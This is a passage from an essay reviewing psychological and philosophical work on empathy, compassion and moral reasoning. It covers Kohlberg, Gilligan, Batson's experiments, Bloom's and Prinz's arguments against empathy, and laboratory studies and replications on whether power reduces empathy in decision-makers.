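Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, thought moral growth was mainly growth in reasoning. In the 1950s he began interviewing boys in and around Chicago about invented dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the money. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug. He scored the boys' reasons rather than their yes or no answers, and sorted the reasons into six stages.

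| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he would go to prison |
| 2 | Serving one's own needs, or a fair exchange | He should, because he needs his wife |
| 3 | Being good in the eyes of family and friends | He should, because a good husband would |
| 4 | Keeping law and order | He shouldn't, because society would collapse if everyone stole |
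| 5 | Rights and rules that people could agree on | He should, because nobody would agree to rank property above life |
| 6 | Universal principles of justice | He should, and for a stranger as much as for his wife |

Kohlberg and his colleagues interviewed 58 of the boys repeatedly over twenty years. The boys moved up the stages in order, with few reversals, and their scores were still rising in their thirties. Most ended up around stages 3 and 4. So few people gave stage 6 answers that Kohlberg dropped the stage from his scoring manual.

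Kohlberg's interviews measure how well a person can justify a choice that has no consequences for him. Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies of moral reasoning and conduct in 1980 and found that people at higher stages behaved better in most of them, but the link was loose. Correlations in this literature are typically about 0.3, so reasoning accounts for roughly 9 percent of the variation in behaviour. That correlation is higher than the 0.14 that Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez found for laboratory games, although much of the conduct studied was behaviour such as cheating on researchers' tests. Scores also rise with years of education, so a minister with two degrees will probably do well in the interview, but voters can't learn much from her score about how she will behave.

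Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had built his scale from interviews with boys. She compared two eleven-year-olds' answers to the Heinz dilemma. Jake reasoned that a life is worth more than money, so Heinz should steal the drug. Amy worried that Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife worse off, and wanted him to talk it over with the druggist. Amy scored lower on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan argued that Amy was reasoning well about something the scale left out, which was what people who depend on each other owe one another. She called this an ethic of care.

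Gilligan's suggestion that women reason about morality in terms of care and men in terms of justice has not held up well. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde pooled the studies in 2000 and found that women used care reasoning slightly more than men (d = 0.28) and justice reasoning slightly less (d = 0.19). Gilligan's criticism of Kohlberg's scale is stronger, since a chief executive could reach stage 5 by talking about rights without ever considering what closing a plant would do to a particular town. But Amy's approach has the same weakness in high office as Slote's.

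### Unable or unwilling

Hoffman and Kohlberg both describe capacities that people build up over time. In *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014), Zaki argues that people often have motives for approaching or avoiding other people's feelings, though they may not realise they are doing it. A callous adult may therefore have developed the capacities Hoffman and Kohlberg describe but avoid using them. People avoid empathy because it hurts, because it may lead them to spend money or effort, or because it gets in the way of beating a competitor. They seek it out because sharing someone's happiness is pleasant, because it brings them closer to others, or because they want to be, or look like, a caring person.

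They can act on these motives at three points. A man can cross the street before he gets close enough to see a beggar's face. If he stays, he can look elsewhere. If he looks, he can decide that the beggar is exaggerating or brought it on himself. In one experiment Zaki describes, passers-by kept further away from an unstaffed charity table when it showed a suffering child than when it showed a healthy one. In Sweden, recycling fell after a retail chain installed machines that let customers give their bottle deposits to charity.

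The Swedish shoppers may have been avoiding a request for money rather than a feeling of empathy. Zaki acknowledges this problem and cites an experiment by Shaw, Batson and Todd that tests avoidance of the feeling more directly. Students chose between a neutral and a moving appeal from a homeless man, and those who expected a chance to help him later were more likely to avoid the moving one. Zaki also admits that the evidence is patchy. Researchers have done dozens of studies on how people view rival groups, but almost none on whether people arrange their lives to avoid them.

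The most striking evidence comes from prisoners with psychopathy, which many psychologists had put down to a fixed inability to share feelings. When the prisoners watched other people in pain, the brain regions that respond to one's own pain were less active than in healthy volunteers. When the researchers told the prisoners to empathize, this activity rose to about the volunteers' level. The change in brain activity doesn't show that they became kinder, and they may have needed an effort that others don't. But they had responded less at least partly because they weren't trying to empathize.

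An adult in power can easily avoid trying to empathise, because other people keep her diary, open her letters and condense complaints into a chart. Caring is also likely to demand more of her, since she could be expected to do something. If she is unwilling to empathise, a course in reading faces will achieve little, because she may already read them well when she wants something from the person. It would make more sense to change what she gains or loses by paying attention. But the difference between being unwilling and being unable can blur with time. Zaki suggests that a doctor who has to suppress her feelings when she first sees a terrible wound may have none to suppress by the thousandth, and that people who keep avoiding others' feelings get less practice at understanding them.

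### Elaine and the electric shocks

The motives Zaki describes are mostly self-interested, which raises an old doubt about whether we ever care about others for their own sake. Perhaps we help only to stop feeling bad. Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that empathic concern (compassion, in the terms used here) makes us want the other person's welfare as an end in itself. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, allow that the helper may benefit too, as long as that benefit is not her ultimate goal.

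In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) tested this question on 44 female students. Each watched another young woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and could then take the remaining shocks in her place. (Elaine was an actress and there were no shocks.) To increase their concern for her, half the students were led to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, while the other half were led to believe she was very different. The researchers also varied how easily students could escape the sight, by requiring some to watch only two of the ten trials and others to watch all ten.

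A student who wants only to end her own discomfort should leave if she can, but leaving doesn't help a student who wants Elaine to stop suffering, because the shocks will continue. The results, with eleven students in each group, were as follows.

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different | 2 of 11 helped | 7 of 11 helped |
| Elaine seems similar | 10 of 11 helped | 9 of 11 helped |

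Students who felt little for Elaine mostly left when they could, while those who felt more for her helped whether or not they could leave. In-Mind's *Altruism* reports consistent results from more than half a dozen experiments with this design.

Groups of eleven are very small, and Batson's findings have rival explanations. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that whatever makes us feel for someone also makes us see part of ourselves in them, so helping them is partly helping ourselves. Once they accounted for this sense of oneness, concern no longer predicted helping. The philosopher Alison Denham notes that many people still read Batson's findings as support for his hypothesis, despite the challenges. Whichever explanation is right, this kind of helping can be unfair. Batson later found that people who felt for one sick child would move her up a waiting list ahead of others.

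For leaders, the more useful half of the table may be the row for students who thought Elaine was unlike them. Most of the people a minister or a founder affects are unlike him, and he can nearly always look away. He is in the same position as the students who were free to leave, of whom two of eleven helped. Among those who could not leave, seven helped, though they had no more reason to feel for Elaine.

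### Telling people to imagine

Later experiments usually dropped the story about similarity and relied on instructions. Researchers told some participants to imagine how a person in distress felt, and others to stay objective and detached. Those who imagined the person's feelings reported more concern, often by more than a standard deviation.

Michael McCullough of the University of California, San Diego, has explained that comparing people told to imagine another's feelings with people told to remain objective cannot show whether imagining raises concern or detachment lowers it. That requires a third group that receives no instructions. In 2018 he, William McAuliffe and two other colleagues compared all three groups online with several hundred people. Participants without instructions rated their concern at 5.67 on a seven-point scale, and those told to remain objective at 5.07, a difference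 of about half a standard deviation. Telling people to imagine the other's feelings did not clearly raise concern above the level reported without instructions.

*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues, 2020) then pooled 177 results from 85 papers and found the same pattern. Telling people to stay detached reduced their concern, but telling them to imagine the sufferer's point of view did not significantly increase it. The finding held up under most corrections for journals' tendency to favour positive results.

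This casts doubt on a popular exercise but is fairly encouraging about people, who seem to feel concern for a stranger in trouble without prompting. It also suggests that an organization can reduce its staff's concern by teaching them to be detached. However, the participants were mostly students who rated their own feelings, usually about a single victim. The researchers also gave them the victim's story, and an executive who never hears the story has nothing to respond to.

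### Can adults still change?

Hoffman gives the least hope that adults can change quickly, because he thinks the guilt that makes people care about a principle comes from years of being corrected as children. Adults can still extend the feelings they already have to new people, by learning how those people live and by holding to principles that cover them. Kohlberg would expect moral reasoning to keep improving with education and practice at seeing a dispute from several sides, though better reasoning may do little to improve conduct. Gilligan would want leaders to stay in contact with particular people who depend on them.

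Zaki thinks adults can change quickly, because much of what looks like character is a response to circumstances. For example, people empathize more with outsiders after learning that their own group values empathy, and believing that empathy can grow makes them more willing to listen when it is hard. He is sceptical of perspective-taking exercises because he finds little evidence that their effects last and some evidence that, in conflicts, they can worsen people's view of the other side. McAuliffe and colleagues report more promising results for compassion training, which in several experiments made people more helpful than other kinds of training did.

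Acting may also come before feeling, as it does in Kim's reading of Mencius. *Helping People in Times of Need Cultivates Empathy Over Time* (2026) proposes that poorer people encounter more hardship, help one another partly to be sure of help later, and become more empathetic as a result. If so, rich people get less of this practice because they don't need to secure help in return, and giving them regular occasions to help might increase their empathy more than asking them to feel it.

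These accounts also differ on how long a change should last. If a course has altered someone's character in the way Hoffman or Kohlberg describes, the effect should last after she returns to work. If the course changed her motives for a while, as Zaki's account allows, the effect should fade once her old incentives return, unless she has formed a habit of empathizing by then.

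## Arguments that empathy misleads people who decide for many

Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, thinks ministers might well govern worse if a course made them lastingly more empathetic. He objects only to affective empathy. He favours compassion, and he regards perspective-taking as a form of intelligence, as useful to con men and torturers as to people who want to do good. His argument is narrower than Gad Saad's attack on "suicidal empathy", which Pope (2026) reviews unfavourably in *What ‘Suicidal Empathy’ gets wrong about the human person*.

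### Bloom's argument

Bloom (2016), in *Against Empathy*, compares empathy to a spotlight. It makes us care more about the person it falls on, but it can point in the wrong place and lights up very little at once. His argument about policy has roughly these steps:

1. We can share the feelings of only one or two particular people at a time.
2. The strength of what we feel therefore doesn't rise with the number of people suffering, and it is greater for people who are attractive, similar to us or close by.
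3. These feelings affect what we do.
4. People who set policy ought to respond to numbers and treat strangers alike.
5. So people who set policy by shared feeling will often choose badly.
6. They have other motives, above all compassion, that would move them to help without the same faults.

Most of Bloom's critics accept much of this argument but not its last step. They doubt that anything would replace empathy if people managed to do without it.

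Bloom's examples often involve policies that prevent harm, a benefit nobody can see. If a girl dies after a vaccination, people feel for her family and the programme may close, even if it was saving many other children. People can't feel for those children's families in the same way, because nobody knows which children would have died without the programme. Bloom also gives a real example, a Massachusetts scheme that let prisoners out on leave. The state ended it after one of them, William Horton, raped a woman while he was out, and the case helped to defeat Governor Michael Dukakis's campaign for president in 1988. Bloom says that analyses even at the time suggested the scheme was reducing assaults and rapes. But voters may have turned against it out of fear for themselves rather than empathy.

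He also blames empathy for some wars, since politicians who want a war tell stories about victims. In an experiment by his group, people read about an invented atrocity against journalists in Egypt or Kenya, and the more empathetic ones favoured a harsher American response. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, reply that anger at wrongdoing starts the aggression, that empathy for the victim only amplifies it, and that empathy for the people about to be bombed would restrain it. That's true, but a president who hears from the victims' families every day is unlikely to hear from the people who would be bombed.

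### The girl on the waiting list

The best-known evidence comes from Batson and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*. Sixty students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a girl with a fatal illness. A charity could offer a treatment that would make the rest of her life more comfortable, but she was low on the waiting list, behind children who were in greater need or had waited longer. The researchers told half the students to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how Sheri felt. They then gave each student the chance to move her up, which would push other children back. (Sheri and the list were inventions.)

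A third of the objective listeners moved the girl up the list, compared with about three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings. The American Scholar's *Feeling No Pain* also reports the second figure. Nobody had recorded interviews with the children she overtook, though they presumably had parents and stories too.

The result is a problem for Bloom as well as for empathy's defenders. Batson measured "empathy" by asking the students how sympathetic, compassionate and tender they felt, so the experiment is largely about compassion, which Bloom recommends. Every group also received instructions, so the gap may come mostly from the objective listeners' detachment, as McAuliffe and colleagues' findings would suggest. If so, a hospital administrator who heard Sheri's interview without instructions would behave more like the students who moved Sheri up the list, and would need training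 in detachment to follow its order.

### One child or millions

Other experiments compare one named victim with many anonymous ones. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a hunger charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have made them less generous to Rokia.

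In another of their experiments, people first either did arithmetic or answered questions about their feelings. The arithmetic reduced gifts to Rokia from $2.34 to $1.26 and made little difference to gifts for the anonymous millions. This made people more even-handed, but only because they gave Rokia less.

The effect is well known but small. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 tests and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving, which accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated one of Small's experiments online with about a thousand people and found no effect. Bloom's claim about numbers doesn't depend entirely on this effect, since people gave no more in response to the statistics than to one girl. But these experiments give little reason to think that people always give more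 to a named victim than to a group.

Whether people see appeals separately or together also matters. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people offered more to save one identified child than to save a group of eight when they saw only one of the two appeals. When people had to choose between them, the preference reversed. A minister who hears appeals one at a time is therefore more likely to go wrong than one who compares them in a single budget.

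Some evidence that empathy favours people like ourselves comes from brain scans. Bloom describes a European study in which male football fans watched another man receive electric shocks. Brain regions that respond to one's own pain were active when the fans believed he supported their team. When they believed he supported a rival, those regions were less active and regions associated with pleasure were more active.

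Compassion may have a different bias. In an experiment Batson describes in his essay for the National Humanities Center, female university students read about someone recovering from an injury. They felt more concern when the victim was a child, a dog or a puppy than when it was a fellow student. A leader who feels more concern for those who seem helpless might neglect surly teenagers and adult men.

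### Zaki's reply

In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, Zaki argues that empathy's biases reflect what people want to feel, so changing their motives can change the biases. He relies partly on a study in which Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne showed people pictures of either one suffering child or eight. People who expected to be asked for money felt less for the eight than for the one, but people who expected no request did not. Those expecting a request apparently thought helping eight children would cost more, and protected themselves by feeling less.

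If this is right, the second step of Bloom's argument describes a habit rather than a fixed limit. That is less reassuring about powerful people, because the head of a foundation always expects to be asked for money.

Zaki also thinks feeling helps people act on their principles. People find it harder to act on abstract principles when they are tired or distracted, and those who receive help feel closer to a helper who visibly cares. In one study he cites, older volunteers lived longer only if they volunteered out of concern for others. (They weren't assigned to volunteer at random, so healthier people may have been more able to care about others.) But he concedes that utilitarian principles, which aim at the greatest total benefit, are a clearer guide than feeling for broad policy. He mainly defends empathy in individuals, which doesn't refute Bloom's argument against using it to set policy.

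### A fixed sum and two claims on it

An invented example shows how much is at stake. The head of a foundation has £1 million left to spend this year. She has met Daniel, who is six and will die without a treatment that costs £1 million. A malaria programme would use the same money to give preventive medicine to young children in a poor country, and its staff estimate that it prevents one death for every £4,000. That comes to

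1,000,000 ÷ 4,000 = 250 deaths prevented.

She will never meet any of the 250, because nobody can tell which children would have died. To justify treating Daniel, she would have to count his life as worth more than 250 others.

Bloom allows some favouritism. In TED's *How empathy gets in the way of a better world* (2024), he said he was right to care more about his sons than about strangers, and imagined each of us dividing a hundred points among ourselves, our families and everyone else. That doesn't help Daniel's case, because he isn't her son and the money isn't hers.

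A better argument for Daniel is that he faces certain death, while each child in the programme faces only a small risk. Some philosophers think we should compare individuals' claims rather than add them up, which would make Daniel's claim the strongest. But about 250 children will die if she accepts this argument, and their parents will lose as much as Daniel's would.

Now suppose the estimate is wrong. The programme gives out the medicine at clinics once a month during the rainy season, and its staff assumed that 80 percent of the children would come. But families plant their crops during the rains, and a mother who walks two hours to the clinic loses a day's planting. Only 10 percent come. Most of the money goes on salaries, which the programme has to pay whoever turns up, so it saves about

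250 × 10 ÷ 80 ≈ 31 children.

Sending health workers door to door would cost 50 percent more per child, but it would reach the 80 percent and save about 167 children.

The foundation head needed to know what a family gives up to visit the clinic in planting season. She would not have learned this by sharing the mothers' fear of malaria or by checking the sums. Working it out is perspective-taking, which Bloom would welcome, since he objects to shared feeling and not to understanding.

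If she imagines herself in the village, she could easily get it wrong and picture a mother with a free morning. In 25 experiments that Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported in 2018, taking another person's perspective didn't make people more accurate at guessing what that person thought or felt, but talking to the person did. Bloom finds it slightly arrogant to assume that he can imagine the life of someone in a very different situation, and thinks it better to listen and then apply principles of fairness. Listening is also difficult here, because villagers who depend on the foundation's money may not want to complain about its clinics.

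### Prinz: morality without empathy

Jesse Prinz, a philosopher at the City University of New York, goes further than Bloom in denying that people need empathy to make moral judgements, to learn right from wrong or to act on what they have learned. Like Hume, he thinks moral judgements are made of feelings, but he thinks Hume chose the wrong ones. In *Against Empathy*, a paper with the same title as Bloom's later book, Prinz (2011) proposes anger, disgust, contempt, guilt and admiration instead.

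Prinz argues, mostly by counterexample, that moral judgement doesn't require empathy. We condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it, and a person whose wallet has been stolen is outraged without empathizing with anybody. He also rejects Slote's theory that approval is warmth we catch from a kind person's motives. Someone who helps a beggar may look down in pity, but an onlooker who approves looks up to the helper in admiration, so the onlooker isn't sharing the helper's feeling.

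Prinz thinks punishment could teach children the morality that Hoffman thought they learned through shared distress. A punished child becomes afraid, sad or ashamed, worries about losing a parent's love, and copies the adults' anger when she sees others do the same thing. People with psychopathy lack empathy and often seem indifferent to moral rules, which fits Hoffman's view. They also feel unusually little fear and sadness, so Prinz suggests that punishment never affected them much. He also points out that autistic people learn moral rules even though they scored low on empathy scales in one study, but he admits that the evidence on their empathy is mixed.

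Persson and Savulescu object that adults can teach a child to be outraged by anything, including work on Sundays. To explain why cruelty is wrong and Sunday work isn't, we have to mention the people cruelty harms, and they doubt that anyone who had never empathized would care much about those people. Anger is also not much use after an earthquake, when nobody has done wrong. Many government decisions also concern people who are poor or ill through nobody's fault.

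Prinz doubts that empathy motivates people strongly, citing studies in which it led them to help only when helping required little of them. He suspects that Batson's students who took Elaine's electric shocks did so partly because they expected to feel guilty if they refused and pleased with themselves if they agreed. Persson and Savulescu reply that a feeling too weak to move us couldn't lead us astray either. I think Prinz can answer that even a weak motive can mislead us when acting on it requires no sacrifice. The students gave up nothing by moving Sheri up the list, because it was the other children who had to wait longer.

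### What would drive rational compassion

Bloom agrees with Hume that reason doesn't motivate people without some feeling. He thinks many feelings can provide that motivation, including guilt, shame, concern for one's reputation and the wish for a better world, but he relies mostly on compassion. In a closing reply to his critics in the Boston Review, he wrote that it is almost surely a mistake to think compassion and empathy come as "a package".

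His main evidence is the work of the neuroscientist Tania Singer, who studied Buddhist meditators such as the monk Matthieu Ricard and then tried similar training on ordinary people. In a 2014 experiment led by Olga Klimecki, volunteers watched film clips of people in distress before and after training. They first practised sharing others' suffering, and the clips then upset them more. Next they practised compassion by cultivating warmth and goodwill towards others. Their distress fell back, they reported more positive feelings, and the clips activated brain regions associated with reward and affiliation. A comparison group that trained its memory instead did not show these changes.

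The experiment suggests that people can learn to face suffering without sharing it. It doesn't show that compassion is possible without empathy, because every volunteer in the trained group practised empathy first. The researchers also measured feelings and brain activity, not the quality of decisions. In an earlier study, Singer's group did find that a short compassion course made people more helpful to strangers in a computer game. But people found compassion more tiring than empathy in the experiment that Khalid and Dickert cite, and a few days of meditation may not resemble what untrained people do when they try to be compassionate.

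Persson and Savulescu think Bloom's compassion has the same faults as empathy. We feel more of it for people we know, for suffering that is near in time, and for one person than for a crowd. They suggest this is because compassion depends on empathy, which they define as vividly imagining another's experience rather than feeling it. Imagination is partly under our control, so reason can direct it. When the foundation head learns that malaria kills 250 children, she could imagine one of them as vividly as she imagines Daniel and remind herself that there are 249 more. They call this reflective empathy. Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, similarly argues that empathy is a virtue, which can be exercised well or badly, rather than a fixed trait.

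Sentimentalists can fairly say that they always proposed correcting sympathy, Hume through the general point of view and Smith through the impartial spectator. Even a review of Bloom in the Claremont Review of Books presents him as updating Smith. Prinz thinks the correction is unrealistic because we rarely take the general point of view, most often because empathy stops us. He would rather weigh the options with "empathetic blinders on".

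The disagreement narrows if we separate working out a policy from sticking to it. Persson and Savulescu concede that people may devise policies best without empathy. They liken sticking to a policy to accepting a pain today to avoid a much worse one next week. Anyone can see that the smaller pain is the better choice, but many people put it off, and vividly imagining next week's pain might stop them. Similarly, the foundation head can see without empathy that 250 is more than one, but she may need empathy to stick to her policy when she has to telephone Daniel's parents.

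Bloom has moved a little in their direction. In the TED interview he said that when he wrote the book he wanted people to widen their concern just by thinking, and that he now sees more use in stories and in working alongside people from other groups. He also likes arrangements that don't depend on how people feel at the time, such as automatic monthly donations. At the Carnegie Council in 2016 he had praised orchestras that put a screen between the judges and the musicians, and suggested fixing in advance the conditions under which a government sends disaster relief. A leader still has to want such rules enough to adopt them, and to keep them when she dislikes the result.

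The interviewer also asked what might go wrong for people who reason their way to morality. The question followed the scandal in effective altruism, the movement to do the most good per pound, after one of its largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to be a fraud. Bloom admitted that people can talk themselves into monstrous things. He suggested bringing in others with different backgrounds and opinions, who could restrain them. This is close to Smith's advice to the prosperous, and just as hard to enforce on people who can choose whom they spend time with.

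### Which objections grow with power

Insensitivity to numbers matters more as decisions reach more people. A passer-by who gives his change to one beggar and ignores nine others has wronged them very little, if at all, but when the foundation head makes the same mistake, 250 people die who could have been saved.

Powerful people are also at greater risk of manipulation, because others have more to gain by playing on their feelings. Bloom repeats a story from the journalist Linda Polman about warlords in Sierra Leone, who said they cut off children's limbs because atrocities brought in foreign aid, which they could tax. A drug company that helps a patient's family get a meeting with the health minister is doing something far milder, but it also seeks to benefit from sympathy for someone who is suffering. Zaki's point that motives shape empathy applies here, because people around a minister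 have an interest in whom she feels for.

Partiality is also harder to excuse in people who decide for many. Most people think a father may save his own child first, but hardly anyone thinks a minister may put her friends' children at the top of a hospital's list. Most ministers would agree, yet empathy can still lead them to favour the well connected, because they feel for the people they meet, who are disproportionately well connected.

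Exhaustion doesn't increase with power and probably decreases. A nurse on a cancer ward sees more suffering in a week than most ministers see in a year, and ministers can have aides summarise it for them. Prinz's argument that people can tell right from wrong without empathy applies to everyone, so it gives no special reason to distrust empathy in the powerful. He also argues that empathy moves people only when helping requires little sacrifice. That is nearly always true for someone spending a public budget, so even a fairly weak feeling could redirect a great deal of money, for good or ill.

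The mistake about planting season also gets worse with power. The further a decision-maker lives from the people she affects, the less she knows about their daily lives, and the fewer of them will tell her that her programme doesn't work. This isn't an objection to empathy, because feeling less would not make her better informed.

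## Laboratory experiments on power and empathy

Distance and flattery could leave a leader badly informed without changing her character, but many psychologists think power also makes people pay less attention to others. To test this, they give students a little power for a few minutes and then check how well the students notice what others think and feel. Several famous studies reported that powerful people had less empathy, but those studies were small, and larger attempts to repeat them have mostly found no effect.

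### Making someone powerful for ten minutes

Researchers usually define power as having more control over what happens to others than they have over what happens to you. They can create this difference in the laboratory by assigning roles. In *Power corrupts co-operation*, Kanso, Hewstone and colleagues had pairs of volunteers do an attention task for money and let some of them decide how to split the pair's winnings. Those who decided did the task less accurately. Often, students only pretend to have a role, such as a manager with an assistant.

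The most common method is to have people write about a memory of power, which is supposed to bring back the feeling. In *From Power to Action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) asked some students to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. Those who recalled having power were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan.

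Students can evidently write a convincing essay about a time they had power without feeling very powerful again. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) used the same writing task to test whether power improves golf putting, and found that it hardly did. Outside readers rated how much power each essay described on a scale from 1 to 8, and the average was 5.43 for the power group and 1.25 for a comparison group. But when the writers rated how much in charge they had felt, on a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 3.53 and 3.27. A second experiment produced a clearer gap (3.94 against 3.23).

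### Why power might turn attention away from others

Most of these experiments draw on a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. According to the theory, powerful people have more rewards available and depend less on others to get them, so they look for opportunities and act freely, while powerless people depend on others who can hurt them, so they watch for threats and hold back. An assistant needs to know whether her manager is in a bad mood, but the manager can usually get through the day without knowing how the assistant feels. If people pay attention to those they depend on, power should reduce perspective-taking, and perhaps compassion too.

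*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, pooled 813 samples with 269,534 people and supported the general theory. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive feeling and less inhibited behaviour, and the feelings explained more of the behaviour than the thinking did. But the analysis did not set out to test empathy. In *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), published by the W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey said power is "like caffeine" because it strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has. Powerful people were more likely to help others and also more likely to be aggressive. On this view, power would make a callous manager worse without doing much harm to a kind one.

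### The founding studies

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and three colleagues asked students who had just written about either having power or being under someone's power to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. You can draw the E to read correctly to someone facing you or to yourself, in which case everyone else sees it backwards. A third of the students who had written about having power drew it to read correctly to themselves, compared with 12 percent of the others. Fewer than sixty students took part, so a few drawings could have changed the result.

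In another experiment from the same paper, 42 students imagined a bad dinner at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emails the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous", which the student knows is sarcasm but the friend does not. Students who had written about having power were more likely to think the friend would notice the sarcasm. The difference was large (d = 0.77), but with so few students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.41. In a further experiment, powerful students were worse than a comparison group at naming the emotions on people's faces.

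In *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had pairs of students tell each other about something that had made them suffer. Students with a stronger sense of power felt less distress and less compassion while listening, and their heart activity suggested that they were better at keeping themselves calm. They read their partner's feelings as accurately as the other students did, which is hard to reconcile with Galinsky's result on faces. The researchers thought the powerful students were less interested in forming a relationship with their partner. That fits Zaki's view that people who seem unable to empathize are often unwilling.

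However, van Kleef's team measured how powerful the students felt rather than assigning them power, so the study can't show that power reduced their compassion. People who are less sensitive to begin with may simply feel more powerful.

When we watch someone move, the parts of our brain that would make the same movement become slightly active, which researchers call motor resonance. In *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014), Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi tested whether power affects this response. Volunteers did the writing task and then watched a video of someone squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers stimulated their brains with magnetic pulses and recorded how strongly their muscles responded. The response was weaker in people who had written about having power than in those who had written about lacking it.

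The experiment had only 45 volunteers in three groups, and scientists recommended repeating it with more, according to The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014). Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* adds that the third group, who wrote about the previous day, did not differ significantly from either of the others. Even so, a public radio story, KMUW's *A sense of power can do a number on your brain* (2013), told listeners that power fundamentally changes how the brain operates. A weak hand-muscle response to a video of a ball also does not rule out concern for other people, and an executive who shows one may still care a good deal about the employees she lays off.

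### What happened when other researchers tried again

The largest test is *Many Labs 3*, in which Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated ten psychological findings at twenty universities and colleges in the United States and Canada, and with an online sample. The restaurant email experiment was one of the ten, and 2,969 people took part in it. They rated how sincere the friend would think the message was, so a higher score means they had set aside knowledge the friend lacked.

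| | Wrote about having power | Wrote about being under someone's power |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 42 students | 3.74 | 4.84 |
| Many Labs 3, 2,969 people | 3.75 | 3.80 |

The difference in the replication was d = 0.03, and the data rule out anything much above 0.10. The powerful groups in the two studies gave almost identical answers. The results differed because the powerless group in the original was unusually good at taking the friend's view, while the one in the replication was ordinary.

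The session packed many short tasks into half an hour, and most of the other effects tested in it also failed to appear or shrank a great deal, so a defender of the original study could blame the session. But the tasks came in random order, so some people reached the power task while still fresh, and Galinsky had advised on the design.

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) retested the letter E result in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, with participants in person and online in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio, where 1 means that power made no difference, was 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.33. In the original experiment, the odds of drawing a self-centred E were about 3.6 times as high in the powerful group. The new range excludes an effect of that size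 in either direction, but a small effect remains possible.

The email and letter E experiments both test perspective-taking. The clearest replication on compassion is of a 2011 paper by Woltin and colleagues, which linked empathic concern to whether people process information in detail or in broad outline. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* records a 2025 attempt to repeat it with 265 people, 136 in a powerful condition and 129 in a powerless one. The two groups did not differ significantly in empathic concern. A study of that size would usually detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one.

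Nobody seems to have directly repeated van Kleef's conversations or the brain-stimulation experiment, but the closest studies have mostly found similar results. Farwaha (2021), in *Exploring Online and Offline Social Hierarchies*, a thesis from Obhi's own laboratory, found more motor resonance in Instagram "followers" than in "leaders". Luo and Schnall (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, reported that powerful people were less empathetic across five studies. According to Luo's thesis, *The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, participants looked at photographs of painful injections into a hand, and in two of the studies they again reported how powerful they felt rather than being given power by the researchers. However, Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, used the writing task and found that power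 did not directly reduce the brain's response to other people's pain.

Small studies with striking results also continue to appear. Guo and Yun (2026), in *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, had 146 Chinese students do the writing task and then rate statements such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions". On a seven-point scale, the powerful group averaged 4.14 and the powerless group 5.33, a d of 1.45. That is nearly twice the size of the original email effect. It is also more than twice the essays' effect on how powerful the students felt, which was only 0.55 of a standard deviation. This is odd because the change in felt power was supposed to cause the change in empathy.

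A simpler explanation is that students who have just described being at someone's mercy feel vulnerable and so report being sensitive. The study had no neutral group, so it can't show whether power lowered empathy or powerlessness raised it. McAuliffe and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments that told people to imagine another's feelings. The distinction matters for leaders because, if powerlessness causes the effect, a person who gains power may only return to a normal level of empathy.

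### Power as responsibility

In other experiments, power made people more attentive. Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park reported in 2001 that students in a powerful role remembered more about the individuals they dealt with than students in a weaker role did. Marianne Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall ran four experiments with more than 400 people in 2009, and in all of them powerful people judged others more accurately than powerless people did. People who imagined themselves as empathetic leaders also did better than people who imagined themselves as selfish ones. One of the researchers' methods was to have people recall a time when they felt powerful, a kind of task that has produced opposite results in different laboratories.

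The difference may depend on what people think their power is for. *A matter of focus* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier work in which people with power treated others more considerately when they were told to look after others' well-being rather than to maximize performance. People who already cared about others also behaved more responsibly when given power. That fits Sabey's comparison with caffeine.

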